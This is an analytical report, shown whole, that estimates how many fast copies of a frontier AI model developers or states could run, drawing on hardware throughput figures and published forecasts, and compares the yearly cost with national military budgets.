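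None of these services comes close to 500 tokens a second. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, reports that Opus 4.6 normally wrote 68.2 tokens a second, so its fast mode would have written about 170. *The Sol Also Rises* gives about 150 for Opus 4.8 in fast mode and about 100 for Codex. These fast services run at 10 to 17 times human speed. A provider might choose such speeds if going much faster on the same hardware were disproportionately expensive.

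The speed-up also applies only to output. The developer version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* says customers shouldn't expect the first token to arrive much sooner. Fast and standard modes keep separate caches, so if an agent switches to fast mode mid-task, its entire context must be read again at the full fast-mode price. With 500,000 tokens of context on Fable 5.2, this costs $8.

### Chips with the weights beside the processors

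The chip company Cerebras sells hardware that avoids much of the memory delay. It makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would usually cut into many chips. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory next to its 900,000 processor cores, and Cerebras (2026) puts the combined memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes a second, about 36 times that of a GB200 rack.

A large model does not fit on one Cerebras wafer, so Cerebras spreads it over several, giving each a group of consecutive layers. Every token passes through the wafers in turn. Far less data has to move between wafers than between chips when many chips share each layer. While one wafer processes a copy's token, the others can process tokens from other copies instead of sitting idle.

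OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol on this hardware in August 2026, at first to a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. That is 75 times human speed, faster than the copies in the standard example. Cerebras says the model has the same weights and numerical precision as on OpenAI's standard service.

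OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Sol Also Rises* presumes it shares its basic training with GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6. If both are right, Cerebras is serving a model of well over a trillion parameters at this speed. An earlier OpenAI model on Cerebras, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, generated more than 1,000 tokens a second, but Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes it as a smaller model, so its speed is weaker evidence about frontier models.

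A model as large as the guess for Mythos 5 would be harder to fit, because its 10 terabytes of weights would fill nearly 230 wafers. A single copy's 115-gigabyte cache would fill more than two and a half additional wafers if Cerebras kept it in the same memory. Copies with very long contexts are therefore a poor match for these chips unless the developer compresses the caches heavily.

Ultrafast is now also available for OpenAI's newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard price, or $120 per million output tokens, until the end of February 2027, and six times, or $240, after that. GPT-6 Astra already costs six times its standard price, or $300 per million output tokens. If these models also run 14 times faster than standard, Steinhardt's rule would make them 3.7 times as expensive, which is between the multiples of three and six that OpenAI charges. But the rule describes how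 to divide a model among chips of one kind, so it can't predict the cost of changing hardware, and neither company has published the serving cost.

Whole tasks speed up less than token output does. In Cerebras's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than on the standard service, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. If output was 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks, and 8% on the exam questions, went to things that faster output doesn't shorten, such as waiting for tools.

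## How many copies have forecasters said could be run?

Most forecasts of very large numbers of copies start from the chips that trained the model. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running one copy, so a developer can run many copies on the same chips once training ends. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property of AI and says that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

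### From training chips to copies

During training, a model processes text and adjusts its weights. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as processing the text, so each token requires about three times as much arithmetic in training as it does when the model is running. Chips that trained a model on a given number of tokens in one year could therefore run it on about three times as many the next year.

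Lukas Finnveden turned this into a formula in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He assumed that developers follow the recipe DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model and train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If a model has p parameters and training takes N seconds, the same chips can afterwards process

3 × 20 × p ÷ N tokens a second

For a model with 100 trillion parameters and a year of training, this comes to about 200 million tokens a second. A larger model needs more compute per token, but its developer also needs many more chips to train it, so the total number of tokens per second rises with the size of the model.

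Finnveden also estimated a minimum. He supposed that the world would want to run human-level models on a quarter of its AI chips, whoever had trained the models. In 2023 that quarter could do about 10²¹ operations a second. The largest model it could train in a year would have about 11 trillion parameters, and it could then run that model at 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. A smaller model would need less compute per token, so the same chips would produce more tokens. Because a larger stock of chips can also train a larger model, the minimum grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so a hundred times as many chips would produce ten times as many tokens.

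A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had reached a much higher figure in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined a model, arriving around 2036, that could do any job a person can do remotely. Working from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ operations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The amount of computing used for training would then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so whoever trained the model could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He compared this to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

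Steinhardt's 2023 forecast starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The compute used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at human speed. Steinhardt expected a training run in 2030 to use 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. By the square-root rule, this increases the running time 180-fold, and it rises another fourfold because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size. The result is about 2.5 million years of work, which Steinhardt lowered to 1.8 million because developers may run short of text. He gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million years.

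### Why the numbers differ

Karnofsky's training run is 100 times larger than Steinhardt's, but that explains only part of the gap between their estimates. At 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second come to 10¹³ per token, which is enough to run a model with 5 trillion active parameters. Training a model of that size with 10³⁰ operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, or 6,700 per parameter instead of 20. Under Steinhardt's assumptions, a developer would use much of that training compute to make the model bigger, and the bigger model would take more compute to run. Steinhardt estimated that a 10³⁰-operation training run would lead to about 18 million years of work.

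Nobody has shown that Karnofsky's ratio is wrong for a human-level model. Training could take far more computing per parameter than it did for Chinchilla if a model has to practise on tasks that take an hour each before it learns anything from them. The more computing a developer uses for training, the more copies it can run afterwards. Finnveden's formula allows for this, and one of his examples with hour-long tasks gives about a trillion tokens a second.

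Steinhardt's and Finnveden's forecasts are close when both are expressed as the number of copies running at human speed. Steinhardt assumed that training would last no more than about 1.2 years, so the training chips could run 1.5 million copies. Finnveden's figure of 23 million tokens a second would be enough for 2.3 million.

A training budget limits only the total number of tokens the copies can write, so estimates based on it can overstate how many fast copies could run at once. Steinhardt suggested that the developer could have 360,000 copies each do a year's work in three days, at 125 times human speed. He cut the total work to a fifth to allow for the extra compute that speed requires. But that work would still take the training chips 1.2 years, so finishing it in three days would require about 150 times as many chips. The training chips could run only about 2,400 copies at that speed.

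*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) applies the argument to hardware that already existed. A cluster of 24,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could run 1.6 million copies of a model with 70 billion parameters. This calculation uses 30 tokens a second per copy, although the text gives the rate as 40, which would allow 1.2 million copies. The post assumes that the same ratio would hold for a human-level model. However, the guessed version of Mythos 5 has almost 19 times as many active parameters as the model in the example.

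The developer must also still have access to the chips it trained on. If it rented them and spent its whole budget on training, it would have no money left to run copies. This would probably cause only a short delay, since investors who paid for a speculative training run would presumably pay as much again to use a model that worked.

### Arithmetic is the wrong thing to count

Karnofsky, Finnveden and Steinhardt all count arithmetic. But memory limits decode, so a cluster writes far fewer tokens than its arithmetic speed suggests.

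The guess about Mythos 5 assumes 200,000 H100s for training, which equal about 80,000 GB300 chips. At the chip-times worked out earlier, these could process 92 million input tokens a second but generate only 5.8 million output tokens a second. That output rate is enough for about 97,000 copies at six times human speed.

If the average context were 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000, the 16-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. The training argument holds in either case, since the developer would still have tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, though not hundreds of millions.

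Amodei bases his "millions of instances" on the same argument, applied to the clusters of about 2027. A developer would need the equivalent of about 2 million H100s to run a million copies of the guessed model at 60 tokens a second, or about six times human speed. Dean expects the leading company to use about that many for training in early 2027 (30% of 7 million). A million copies is therefore a reasonable figure for a cluster of that size at this speed, but not at 100 times human speed.

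### What if the ability comes from longer thinking?

The training argument assumes that developers make models more capable by training them more. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) asks what happens if they instead let models think longer before answering. OpenAI had recently shown with its o1 model that this works for difficult mathematics, while reports suggested that larger training runs were producing only modest gains.

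Ord argues that if a model needs 100 times as much computing per answer, the chips that trained it can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. His rule of thumb is that ten times more computing per answer improves a model about as much as five times more training, so a hundredfold increase would match a 25-fold increase in training. By Finnveden's formula, a developer that trained 25 times more would have a cluster able to run five times as many copies as before, while one that increased computing per answer instead would still have its old cluster and could run only a hundredth as many.

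Ord acknowledges in a footnote that it may be better to think of the same number of copies working 100 times more slowly. This version fits the definition of a copy used here, because longer thinking doesn't change how many tokens the chips write per second. It means that each task takes more tokens, so a copy that writes at 50 times human speed could still finish a task later than a person would.

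Developers did move in this direction in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a best guess, with "extremely wide" uncertainty, that no leading company completed a training run that year substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February. Models still improved a great deal, partly because they reasoned for longer. If Mythos 5 really has 10 trillion parameters, larger training runs had resumed by 2026.

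A comment on Finnveden's post reports that a leading system for fixing software bugs used a median of 2.6 million tokens per fix, and nearly 12 million or more in one case out of ten. Most of the tokens agents process are input. If the share here was 98%, as in the OpenRouter logs, the system wrote about 52,000 tokens for a typical fix. Writing that many at human speed would take an hour and a half, which is not obviously slower than a programmer.

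For longer work, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* reports that Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated researcher when it set copies of Claude to work on a problem in AI alignment. The post uses the list prices of Claude Opus 4.6, which are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If each researcher read as much as today's agents do and Anthropic's cache discount was 90%, $22 would buy between 235,000 and 364,000 output tokens, or 65 to 101 tokens a second over the hour. Opus 4.6 normally wrote about 68 tokens a second. On these assumptions, each researcher used about as much computing as one or two ordinary copies. Even if the whole $22 went on output, each would have used less computing than four ordinary copies.

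This evidence counts against needing 100 copies for every researcher. It is less relevant to Ord's other version, in which each copy works slowly, because that version depends on how much the researchers achieved in an hour. Ord offered the factor of 100 as an example, so a smaller factor wouldn't refute him.

Finnveden had expected something similar in 2023. He thought early systems would work through many more explicit thoughts than a skilled person needs. In a later discussion of his post, he wrote that models like o1 probably still fit that description.

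A developer can also reverse the trade through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a more capable one. This takes more computing for training and less for each answer afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that a tenfold increase in training computing can replace roughly a tenfold increase in computing per answer. It is quite unsure of the ratio and expects the trade to work only over a few factors of ten. The first model to reach some level of ability may therefore need much more computing to run than its successors.

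### The copies in *AI 2027*

Dean started from a company's supply of chips rather than from a training run. In his forecast, the leading company uses an average of 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027, with 6% of them running copies that automate its research. It doesn't use a larger share because running more copies would leave too few chips for their experiments. The 6% share is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or 4,000 of the hypothetical inference chips from his memory example. These run 300,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters, each writing 230 tokens a second.

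He reached this by working out a slow and a fast way to use 1,000 chips and choosing a point in between. The slow way is the case of 440 copies per chip, each writing 45 tokens a second. For the fast way, he spreads each set of weights over ten chips and serves only ten copies with it:

- A thousand chips make 100 groups of ten, so there are 1,000 copies in total.
- Each step reads 5 terabytes of weights and ten caches of 25 gigabytes, or about 5.3 terabytes.
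- Ten chips read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

The copies are 30 times faster than in the slow case, but together they write 1.35 million tokens a second instead of 20 million.

The figure of 300,000 copies can be checked with the same method. If 4,000 chips are split into groups of ten, they hold 400 sets of weights, and each set serves 750 copies. At each step, a group reads 5 terabytes of weights and 18.75 terabytes of caches. Since its ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second, each copy would write 303 tokens a second, more than Dean's 230. Groups of four chips would give almost exactly 230.

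| How 4,000 chips are arranged | Copies | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, all copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chip per set of weights, 440 copies each | 1,760,000 | 45 | 79 million |
| Four chips per set, 300 copies each | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Ten chips per set, 750 copies each | 300,000 | 303 | 91 million |
| Ten chips per set, 10 copies each | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5.4 million |

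By this method, the standard example's 200,000 copies at 500 tokens a second would need about 5,300 of these chips in groups of ten.

All of these figures assume that the chips read memory at their full rated speed with no delays. Epoch AI's corrections for current hardware (30% of rated bandwidth and a fixed 5 milliseconds per step) would cut the 303 tokens a second to about 63. Dean also assumed one token per step, and generating three per step would bring the speed back up to about 190 tokens a second.

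The arithmetic is a bigger problem, because Dean checked only the memory. If every token used all 10 trillion parameters, 69 million tokens a second would take 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, but the 4,000 chips can do only about 8 × 10²⁰ at one byte per number. The chips could still run his number of copies if the model were split into experts. He assumes that a model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, takes the same resources to run as his 10-trillion-parameter model. It needs only a quarter of the arithmetic. It has twice the weights to read, but with the chips in groups of ten, each copy would still write 250 tokens a second.

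Even then, the count leaves little compute for reading input. At the caching rates assumed earlier, today's agents take in 2.5 to 10 new input tokens for each token they write. Prefill at that rate would take one to four times the 4,000 chips' total arithmetic capacity. Dean's 300,000 copies are plausible if they spend most of their time thinking, but the same chips would run far fewer copies that work like today's coding agents.

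### Dean's later figures

The number of copies and their speed both rise during 2027 in Dean's table, as the company adds chips and shrinks its model.

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Parameters | Copies | Tokens a second, each copy | Tokens a second, all copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
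| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

The summary at the top of his supplement gives a higher figure for the end of the year: about a million copies at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second each. That is about 667 million tokens a second in total, 2.6 times the figure in the table for the same quarter and the same 6% of the company's computing. Even if "words" is a slip for "tokens", the total would still be nearly twice the table's figure.

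The summary figure may be possible. 10,000 chips writing 667 million tokens a second could read at most 11 gigabytes per token, less than half of the 25-gigabyte cache that Dean gives each copy of the larger model. A model with 2 trillion parameters might have a cache of 11 gigabytes or less. But Dean gives a calculation for the table's approach and none for the higher summary figure, so the table's figure is better to quote.

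### What a token costs in *AI 2027*

Dean's figures imply a cost of about $2.20 per million output tokens in the first quarter of 2027 and about $1.30 by the fourth, though he doesn't give a price per token himself. The first-quarter cost is $1.2 billion (6% of the company's $20 billion in computing spending) divided by about 540 trillion tokens (69 million a second for three months).

Counting only the price of the chips gives a much lower cost. Dean assumes that each chip costs $600,000, so 4,000 chips cost $2.4 billion, or about $0.28 per million tokens over four years. The $600,000 is close to the manufacturing cost, because the company designs the chip itself and doesn't pay another designer's profit. It also excludes buildings, cooling and electricity. The $2.20 figure is fairer because it uses the company's average cost of computing.

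Even $2.20 is less than a fifth of the $12.50 estimated for Mythos 5. The gap has two parts:

- Memory bandwidth is 2.2 times as expensive in the Mythos 5 estimate. Dean's chip is really about the size of a GB300 rack, with 720 terabytes a second of bandwidth against the rack's 576, and slightly less memory. His company pays about $1.2 million a year for each one. A rack costs about $2.1 million a year to rent at $3.30 per chip-hour.
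- Each output token needs 2.6 times as much bandwidth, mainly because the contexts are longer. Dean assumes an average of 20,000 tokens, and the Mythos 5 estimate assumes 500,000. His cache is larger for each token of context, which offsets part of the difference.

The two estimates are also for different speeds. Under Steinhardt's rule, running Mythos 5 at 230 tokens a second instead of 60 would raise its cost to about $25, or 11 times Dean's figure.

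Context length affects the estimate most. If Dean's copies had 500,000 tokens of context each, his 4,000 chips could hold only about 99,000 of them, each writing 45 tokens a second at a cost of about $34 per million tokens. A context of 20,000 tokens was normal for a chatbot when he wrote in April 2025, but an agent that works on research for days will probably need more, unless it can keep its notes short.

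### Have the authors changed their minds?

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that Dean did the compute forecast early in the project and the team then used the results in the story. Lifland thought they could have adjusted those numbers later without changing the story much, which suggests that the exact number of copies was never very important to the plot.

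Updates to the AI 2027 scenario have mostly revised its dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that computing had grown roughly on schedule but that overall AI progress was slower, at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace. At 65%, by its estimate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. The forecasters expected further delay from slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses company revenue and measured gains in research speed to estimate when AI will automate coding.

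If chips arrive on time but capable models arrive late, a company would have more chips by the time it had a model worth copying, so it could run more copies at first. The hypothetical chip isn't an obstacle either, because 5,000 GB300 racks would match the memory bandwidth of its 4,000 units. That bandwidth is about 4% of the 70 million terabytes a second that Epoch AI estimated for all the world's AI chips in March 2026.

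### The estimates on one scale

The table converts every estimate to output tokens a second. Karnofsky didn't use tokens, so each of his copies is counted as writing 10 tokens a second. Amodei's "millions" is counted as one million, the least he can have meant. The speed he gives for them appears twice, once as the 27 tokens a second implied by his footnote and once as 10 to 100 times human speed, using this report's definition of human speed. Ord's objection doesn't change the totals, because it concerns how much work is done per token.

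Karnofsky, Finnveden and Steinhardt probably overestimate how many copies their assumed chips could run, because they account for arithmetic but not memory. Only Steinhardt and Dean allow for the throughput lost by making copies faster.

| Estimate | Copies | Speed of each copy | Output tokens a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, model arriving around 2036 | 300 million | human speed | 3 billion |
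| Finnveden, a quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | about 500,000 | 50 tokens a second | 23 million |
| Steinhardt, training chips of 2030 | 1.5 million | human speed (8.4 tokens a second) | 13 million |
| Steinhardt, with about 150 times as many chips for three days | 360,000 | 125 times human speed | 380 million |
| *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, 70-billion-parameter model | 1.6 million | 30 tokens a second | 48 million |
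| Amodei, speed from his footnote | 1 million or more | 27 tokens a second | 27 million or more |
| Amodei, 10 to 100 times human speed as defined here | 1 million or more | 100 to 1,000 tokens a second | 100 million to 1 billion or more |
| *AI 2027*, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times human speed (400 tokens a second) | 80 million |
| *AI 2027*, later point on the same chart | 300,000 | 50 times human speed (667 tokens a second) | 200 million |
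| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 300,000 | 230 tokens a second | 69 million |
| Dean, fourth quarter of 2027 | 600,000 | 430 tokens a second | 258 million |
| Dean, summary figure for the end of 2027 | 1 million | 667 tokens a second | 667 million |
| Guessed version of Mythos 5 on its own training chips | 97,000 | 60 tokens a second | 5.8 million |
| Standard example | 200,000 | 500 tokens a second | 100 million |

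## What would 200,000 fast copies cost a year, and which states could pay?

The standard example produces about 3.15 quadrillion output tokens a year, so every $1 of cost per million output tokens adds about $3.15 billion to the yearly bill. All the serving costs are based on a guess that Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active.

- Output alone costs $12.50 per million tokens, which makes $39 billion a year.
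- The input that goes with it raises the cost to between $14.40 and $20.20 per million output tokens, or $46 to $64 billion a year.
- Those costs are for copies that write 60 tokens a second. At 500 tokens a second, output costs about three times as much, or $37.50 per million, while the input costs the same as before. The total is $39.40 to $45.20 per million output tokens, or $124 to $143 billion a year.
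- At Mythos 5's list prices, a customer would pay $121 to $187 per million output tokens, or $382 to $590 billion a year, before any surcharge for speed.

The $46 to $64 billion would pay for about 1.7 million copies running at six times human speed. Producing the same amount of text with 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed would cost $79 billion more.

At $18 to $28 per million output tokens, a rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts, 200,000 fast copies would cost $57 to $88 billion a year. That is a little above the estimate for copies at ordinary speed.

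The table adds a larger and a slower set of copies.

| Copies and speed | Output tokens a second | Serving cost if speed cost nothing extra | Serving cost at the stated speed | Mythos 5 list price, no surcharge for speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 at 10 times human speed | 20 million | $9–13 billion | $11–15 billion | $76–118 billion |
| 200,000 at 50 times (standard example) | 100 million | $46–64 billion | $124–143 billion | $382–590 billion |
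| 1 million at 50 times | 500 million | $228–319 billion | $622–713 billion | $1.9–3.0 trillion |

At 10 times human speed, a copy writes 100 tokens a second. By Steinhardt's rule, each token then costs only 1.3 times as much as it would at 60 tokens a second. Copies at this speed write a fifth as much text as those in the standard example, for about a tenth of the money.

### Who would pay which price?

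A developer that rents its chips on long contracts would pay the $124 to $143 billion. One that owns its chips would pay $100 to $115 billion, at about $2.65 per chip-hour. Either would also give up sales to customers.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The standard example would cost more than three times as much as all the computing Anthropic now runs, including training and customer service. But Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year, and at that pace it would reach the example's $124 to $143 billion a year around the middle of 2027.

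Anthropic has already signed contracts on this scale. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything.

But those contracts have to cover all of the company's work. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, the copies that automate research get 6% of the leading company's computing. At that share, a developer running the standard example would need a total computing budget of more than $2 trillion a year. The company in his forecast spends about $80 billion a year and can still run its copies because his figures imply a cost of only $2.20 per million output tokens. At that rate, the standard example would cost $7 billion a year.

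The list price is what a member of the public pays for tokens through Anthropic's ordinary service. Prices have fallen since Mythos 5, and the same purchase would cost $217 to $398 billion at Mythos 5.2 prices. That is three to six times Anthropic's total revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. Anthropic couldn't fill an order that large, and any buyer placing one would negotiate the price.

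The ordinary service does not run at 500 tokens a second. The closest option on sale is OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6.2 Astra. The output alone for 200,000 copies would cost $378 billion a year at the introductory price of $120 per million tokens, and $757 billion at the later price of $240.

A state would probably pay between serving cost and list price. Governments mostly buy electricity and steel from private companies, even though their armies depend on both, and they may buy AI the same way. If the contract gave the developer a 50% gross margin, the standard example would cost the state $249 to $285 billion a year. A state that ran the model itself, with or without the developer's permission, could pay only the serving cost.

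A state that needed the chips urgently would also pay more for them. SpaceX has sold computing to Anthropic and Google at an estimated 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term rate. At those rates, a state would pay $320 to $570 billion a year before the developer earned anything.

### What changes the bill most?

The cost depends heavily on the size of the model. If Mythos 5 were a quarter of the guessed size, with 2.5 trillion parameters and 325 billion of them active, its weights would take up 7.5 terabytes less memory in each rack. Each copy's KV cache would also be half as large, by the rule of thumb that cache size scales with the square root of the active parameters. A rack could then hold 307 copies instead of 87, and at ordinary speed a million output tokens would cost about $3.50 instead of $12.50.

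A model four times the guessed size would need four racks to hold 174 copies, so its output would cost twice as much, or $25 per million tokens. Its input would cost four times as much.

The next table makes one change at a time to the standard example. Except where noted, it keeps the assumption that speed triples the cost, though a smaller model would probably be cheaper to speed up.

| Change | Yearly bill |
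| --- | --- |
| None | $124–143 billion |
| KV cache of 23 kilobytes per token, not 230 | $18–36 billion |
| Average context of 100,000 tokens, not 500,000 | $30–48 billion |
| Model a quarter of the size | $35–40 billion |
| Model four times the size | $261–334 billion |
| No extra cost for speed | $46–64 billion |
| Speed makes output six times as expensive, not three | $243–261 billion |
| Input makes up 98.8% of tokens, not 98% | $129–159 billion |
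| Chips cost $2.65 an hour, not $3.30 | $100–115 billion |
| Mythos 5.2 list price, no surcharge for speed | $217–398 billion |
| Mythos 5 list price, no surcharge for speed | $382–590 billion |

The bill depends most on how much memory the copies use, which is determined by the length of their contexts and how much each token takes up. Chip prices are much easier to look up, but they change the bill by only about a fifth.

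Several of these changes could apply together. A model a quarter of the size with contexts of 100,000 tokens would cut the bill to $8 to $13 billion, close to what Dean's figures imply. If the model were four times the guessed size and speed made output six times as expensive, the bill would be about $500 to $570 billion. The serving cost alone is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 70.

The low end of that range is unlikely because copies that work on research for days will probably need long contexts, and Anthropic's margins are some evidence against a serving cost far below the guess. The high end is also unlikely because it requires a model four times larger than one that is already very large by current standards, running on chips badly suited to fast output.

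The cost also depends on the definition of human speed. If people think at 1.7 tokens a second, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a copy at 50 times human speed writes about 83 tokens a second, which is close to ordinary model speed. The 200,000 copies would then write a sixth as much text for $9 to $12 billion a year, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate.

Unless otherwise noted, the comparisons with state budgets use $124 to $143 billion, the cost to a state that has access to the model and rents chips at long-term rates.

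### The United States

The US government spent $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Treasury figures in Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The standard example would have added 1.7 to 1.9% to that total. Its cost equals 14 to 16% of that year's defence spending, which was $917 billion according to Reuters' *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (2026).

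The Treasury made an unplanned payment of about this size during the year, when it refunded $145 billion to companies that had paid tariffs imposed by President Trump and struck down by the Supreme Court. It also paid $1.05 trillion in net interest on the national debt, according to The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026). The copies would cost about as much as six or seven weeks of that interest.

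Planned increases in U.S. federal spending are larger than the copies' annual cost. The July edition of the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) includes budget estimates of $7.54 trillion in total spending for fiscal 2026 and $8.09 trillion for fiscal 2027. The copies would cost about a quarter of that $550 billion increase. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the president's request for 2027 would add $2.4 trillion to discretionary defense spending over ten years. That averages $240 billion a year, and the copies would cost a little over half of that. Congress would still have to approve the money.

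The government would also have to raise the money. It ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, and borrowing to pay for the copies would have made that deficit 6 to 7% larger. That is a significant cost, but a government that already borrows this much could afford it.

At Mythos 5's list prices, the bill would be 5 to 8% of all federal spending and 42 to 64% of defence spending. A million copies at 50 times human speed would take 8 to 10% of federal spending even at serving cost. The United States could pay either bill in an emergency, but it would have to make large cuts elsewhere, raise taxes or borrow much more.

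Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses is unaffordable at these costs. If each genius is one copy running at 10 times human speed, the country would cost $2.9 to $3.8 trillion a year, or 53 to 70% of US government revenue in fiscal 2026. At the 27 tokens a second implied by the footnote in his 2024 essay, which is less than three times human speed, the copies would cost about $610 to $860 billion a year, or at least two thirds of US defence spending.

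### Other states

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes military spending figures for every large state using a single definition, so they are easier to compare than the states' own budgets. The table uses its figures for calendar year 2025 (SIPRI, 2026). SIPRI's figure for the United States differs from the Treasury's partly because it covers a different twelve months and includes military aid to other countries. The shares of GDP (a country's total yearly output) are calculated from SIPRI's figures.

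| State | Military spending, 2025 | Standard example as a share of military spending | Standard example as a share of GDP | 200,000 copies at 10 times human speed, as a share of military spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $954 billion | 13–15% | 0.4–0.5% | 1–2% |
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | 37–42% | 0.6–0.7% | 3–4% |
| Germany | $114 billion | 109–125% | 2.5–2.9% | 10–13% |
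| India | $92 billion | 135–155% | 3.1–3.6% | 12–16% |
| United Kingdom | $89 billion | 140–160% | 3.4–3.8% | 13–17% |
| France | $68 billion | 183–210% | 3.7–4.2% | 17–22% |
| Singapore | $17 billion | 715–820% | 21–25% | 66–87% |

China is the only other state on the list that could pay for the standard example with less than it spends on its armed forces. The cost would be a large share of its military spending but well under 1% of its GDP, because China spends a smaller share of GDP on its military than the United States does. China may not be able to get the chips, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

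The standard example would cost more than Germany, India, the United Kingdom or France spends on its entire armed forces. Each of them could afford 200,000 copies at 10 times human speed, but this would still cost as much as a major military programme. The slower copies would cost about as much as the $13.9 billion the United States allocated to its Virginia-class submarines in 2025.

Germany has the most room to increase its military spending. It has promised to raise it from 2.3% of GDP to 3.5% by 2029, an increase of about $60 billion a year at its 2025 GDP. It also no longer counts military spending above 1% of GDP towards its constitutional limit on borrowing, so it can pay for much of the increase with debt. The whole increase would roughly cover the cost of generating the standard example's text at ordinary speed, which is $46 to $64 billion, but Germany intends to spend the money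 on tanks and ammunition.

A group of states could afford much more. The European members of NATO together spent $559 billion on their militaries in 2025, and the standard example would cost 22 to 26% of that. They would have to agree on who controlled the copies, which could be harder than agreeing on how to pay for them.

Singapore could hardly pay for the standard example in peacetime, since it would cost more than a fifth of the country's GDP. It could afford 200,000 copies at 10 times human speed if the model were a quarter of the size and used contexts of 100,000 tokens. That would cost $0.9 to $1.8 billion a year, or 5 to 10% of Singapore's military spending. Norway has a similar military budget, so the same is true of Norway.

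A state that thought its survival was at stake could pay more than its peacetime budget suggests. Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its military in 2025, Israel 7.8% and Russia 7.5%. The standard example would cost France about 4% of GDP on top of the 2% it already spends on defence, for a total of about 6%, which is still below Israel's share. To spend that much, France would have to believe that its survival depended on the copies, probably well before it could check whether this was true.

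### Buying the chips

A yearly rental price spreads out the cost of the chips and buildings, which someone has to buy before the first copy can run. A state that bought its own would pay a very large sum at the start and much smaller sums afterwards.

The owner's cost of $2.65 per chip-hour, or about $23,200 a year for each GB300 chip, gives a rough estimate of the upfront cost. If a fifth of the yearly cost goes on electricity, repairs and staff, and the rest pays back the purchase over five years without interest, each chip costs about $93,000 up front, including its share of the building and other equipment.

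The standard example needs between 4.3 and 5.0 million of these chips at the speed it assumes. On these assumptions:

- Buying them costs $401 to $460 billion, once.
- Running them costs $20 to $23 billion a year.
- Averaged over five years, the total is $100 to $115 billion a year, the same as the owner's bill worked out earlier.

The up-front payment is 44 to 50% of annual US defence spending, or six to seven years of French military spending. The running cost is about 2% of US defence spending, or about a third of France's military budget. In principle, then, some states that could not afford to buy the chips could afford to run copies on them.

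A government might avoid the up-front cost by taking over chips that companies had already bought. If it paid no compensation, 200,000 fast copies would cost it only the $20 to $23 billion a year. But the companies and their customers would lose the use of those chips, so the economy would bear most of the cost that the government avoided.

Owning chips also carries a risk that renting doesn't. If a new generation made the purchased chips uncompetitive after three years instead of five, the purchase would add $134 to $153 billion to each year's cost, rather than $80 to $92 billion.

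### State programmes, Apollo and the technology companies

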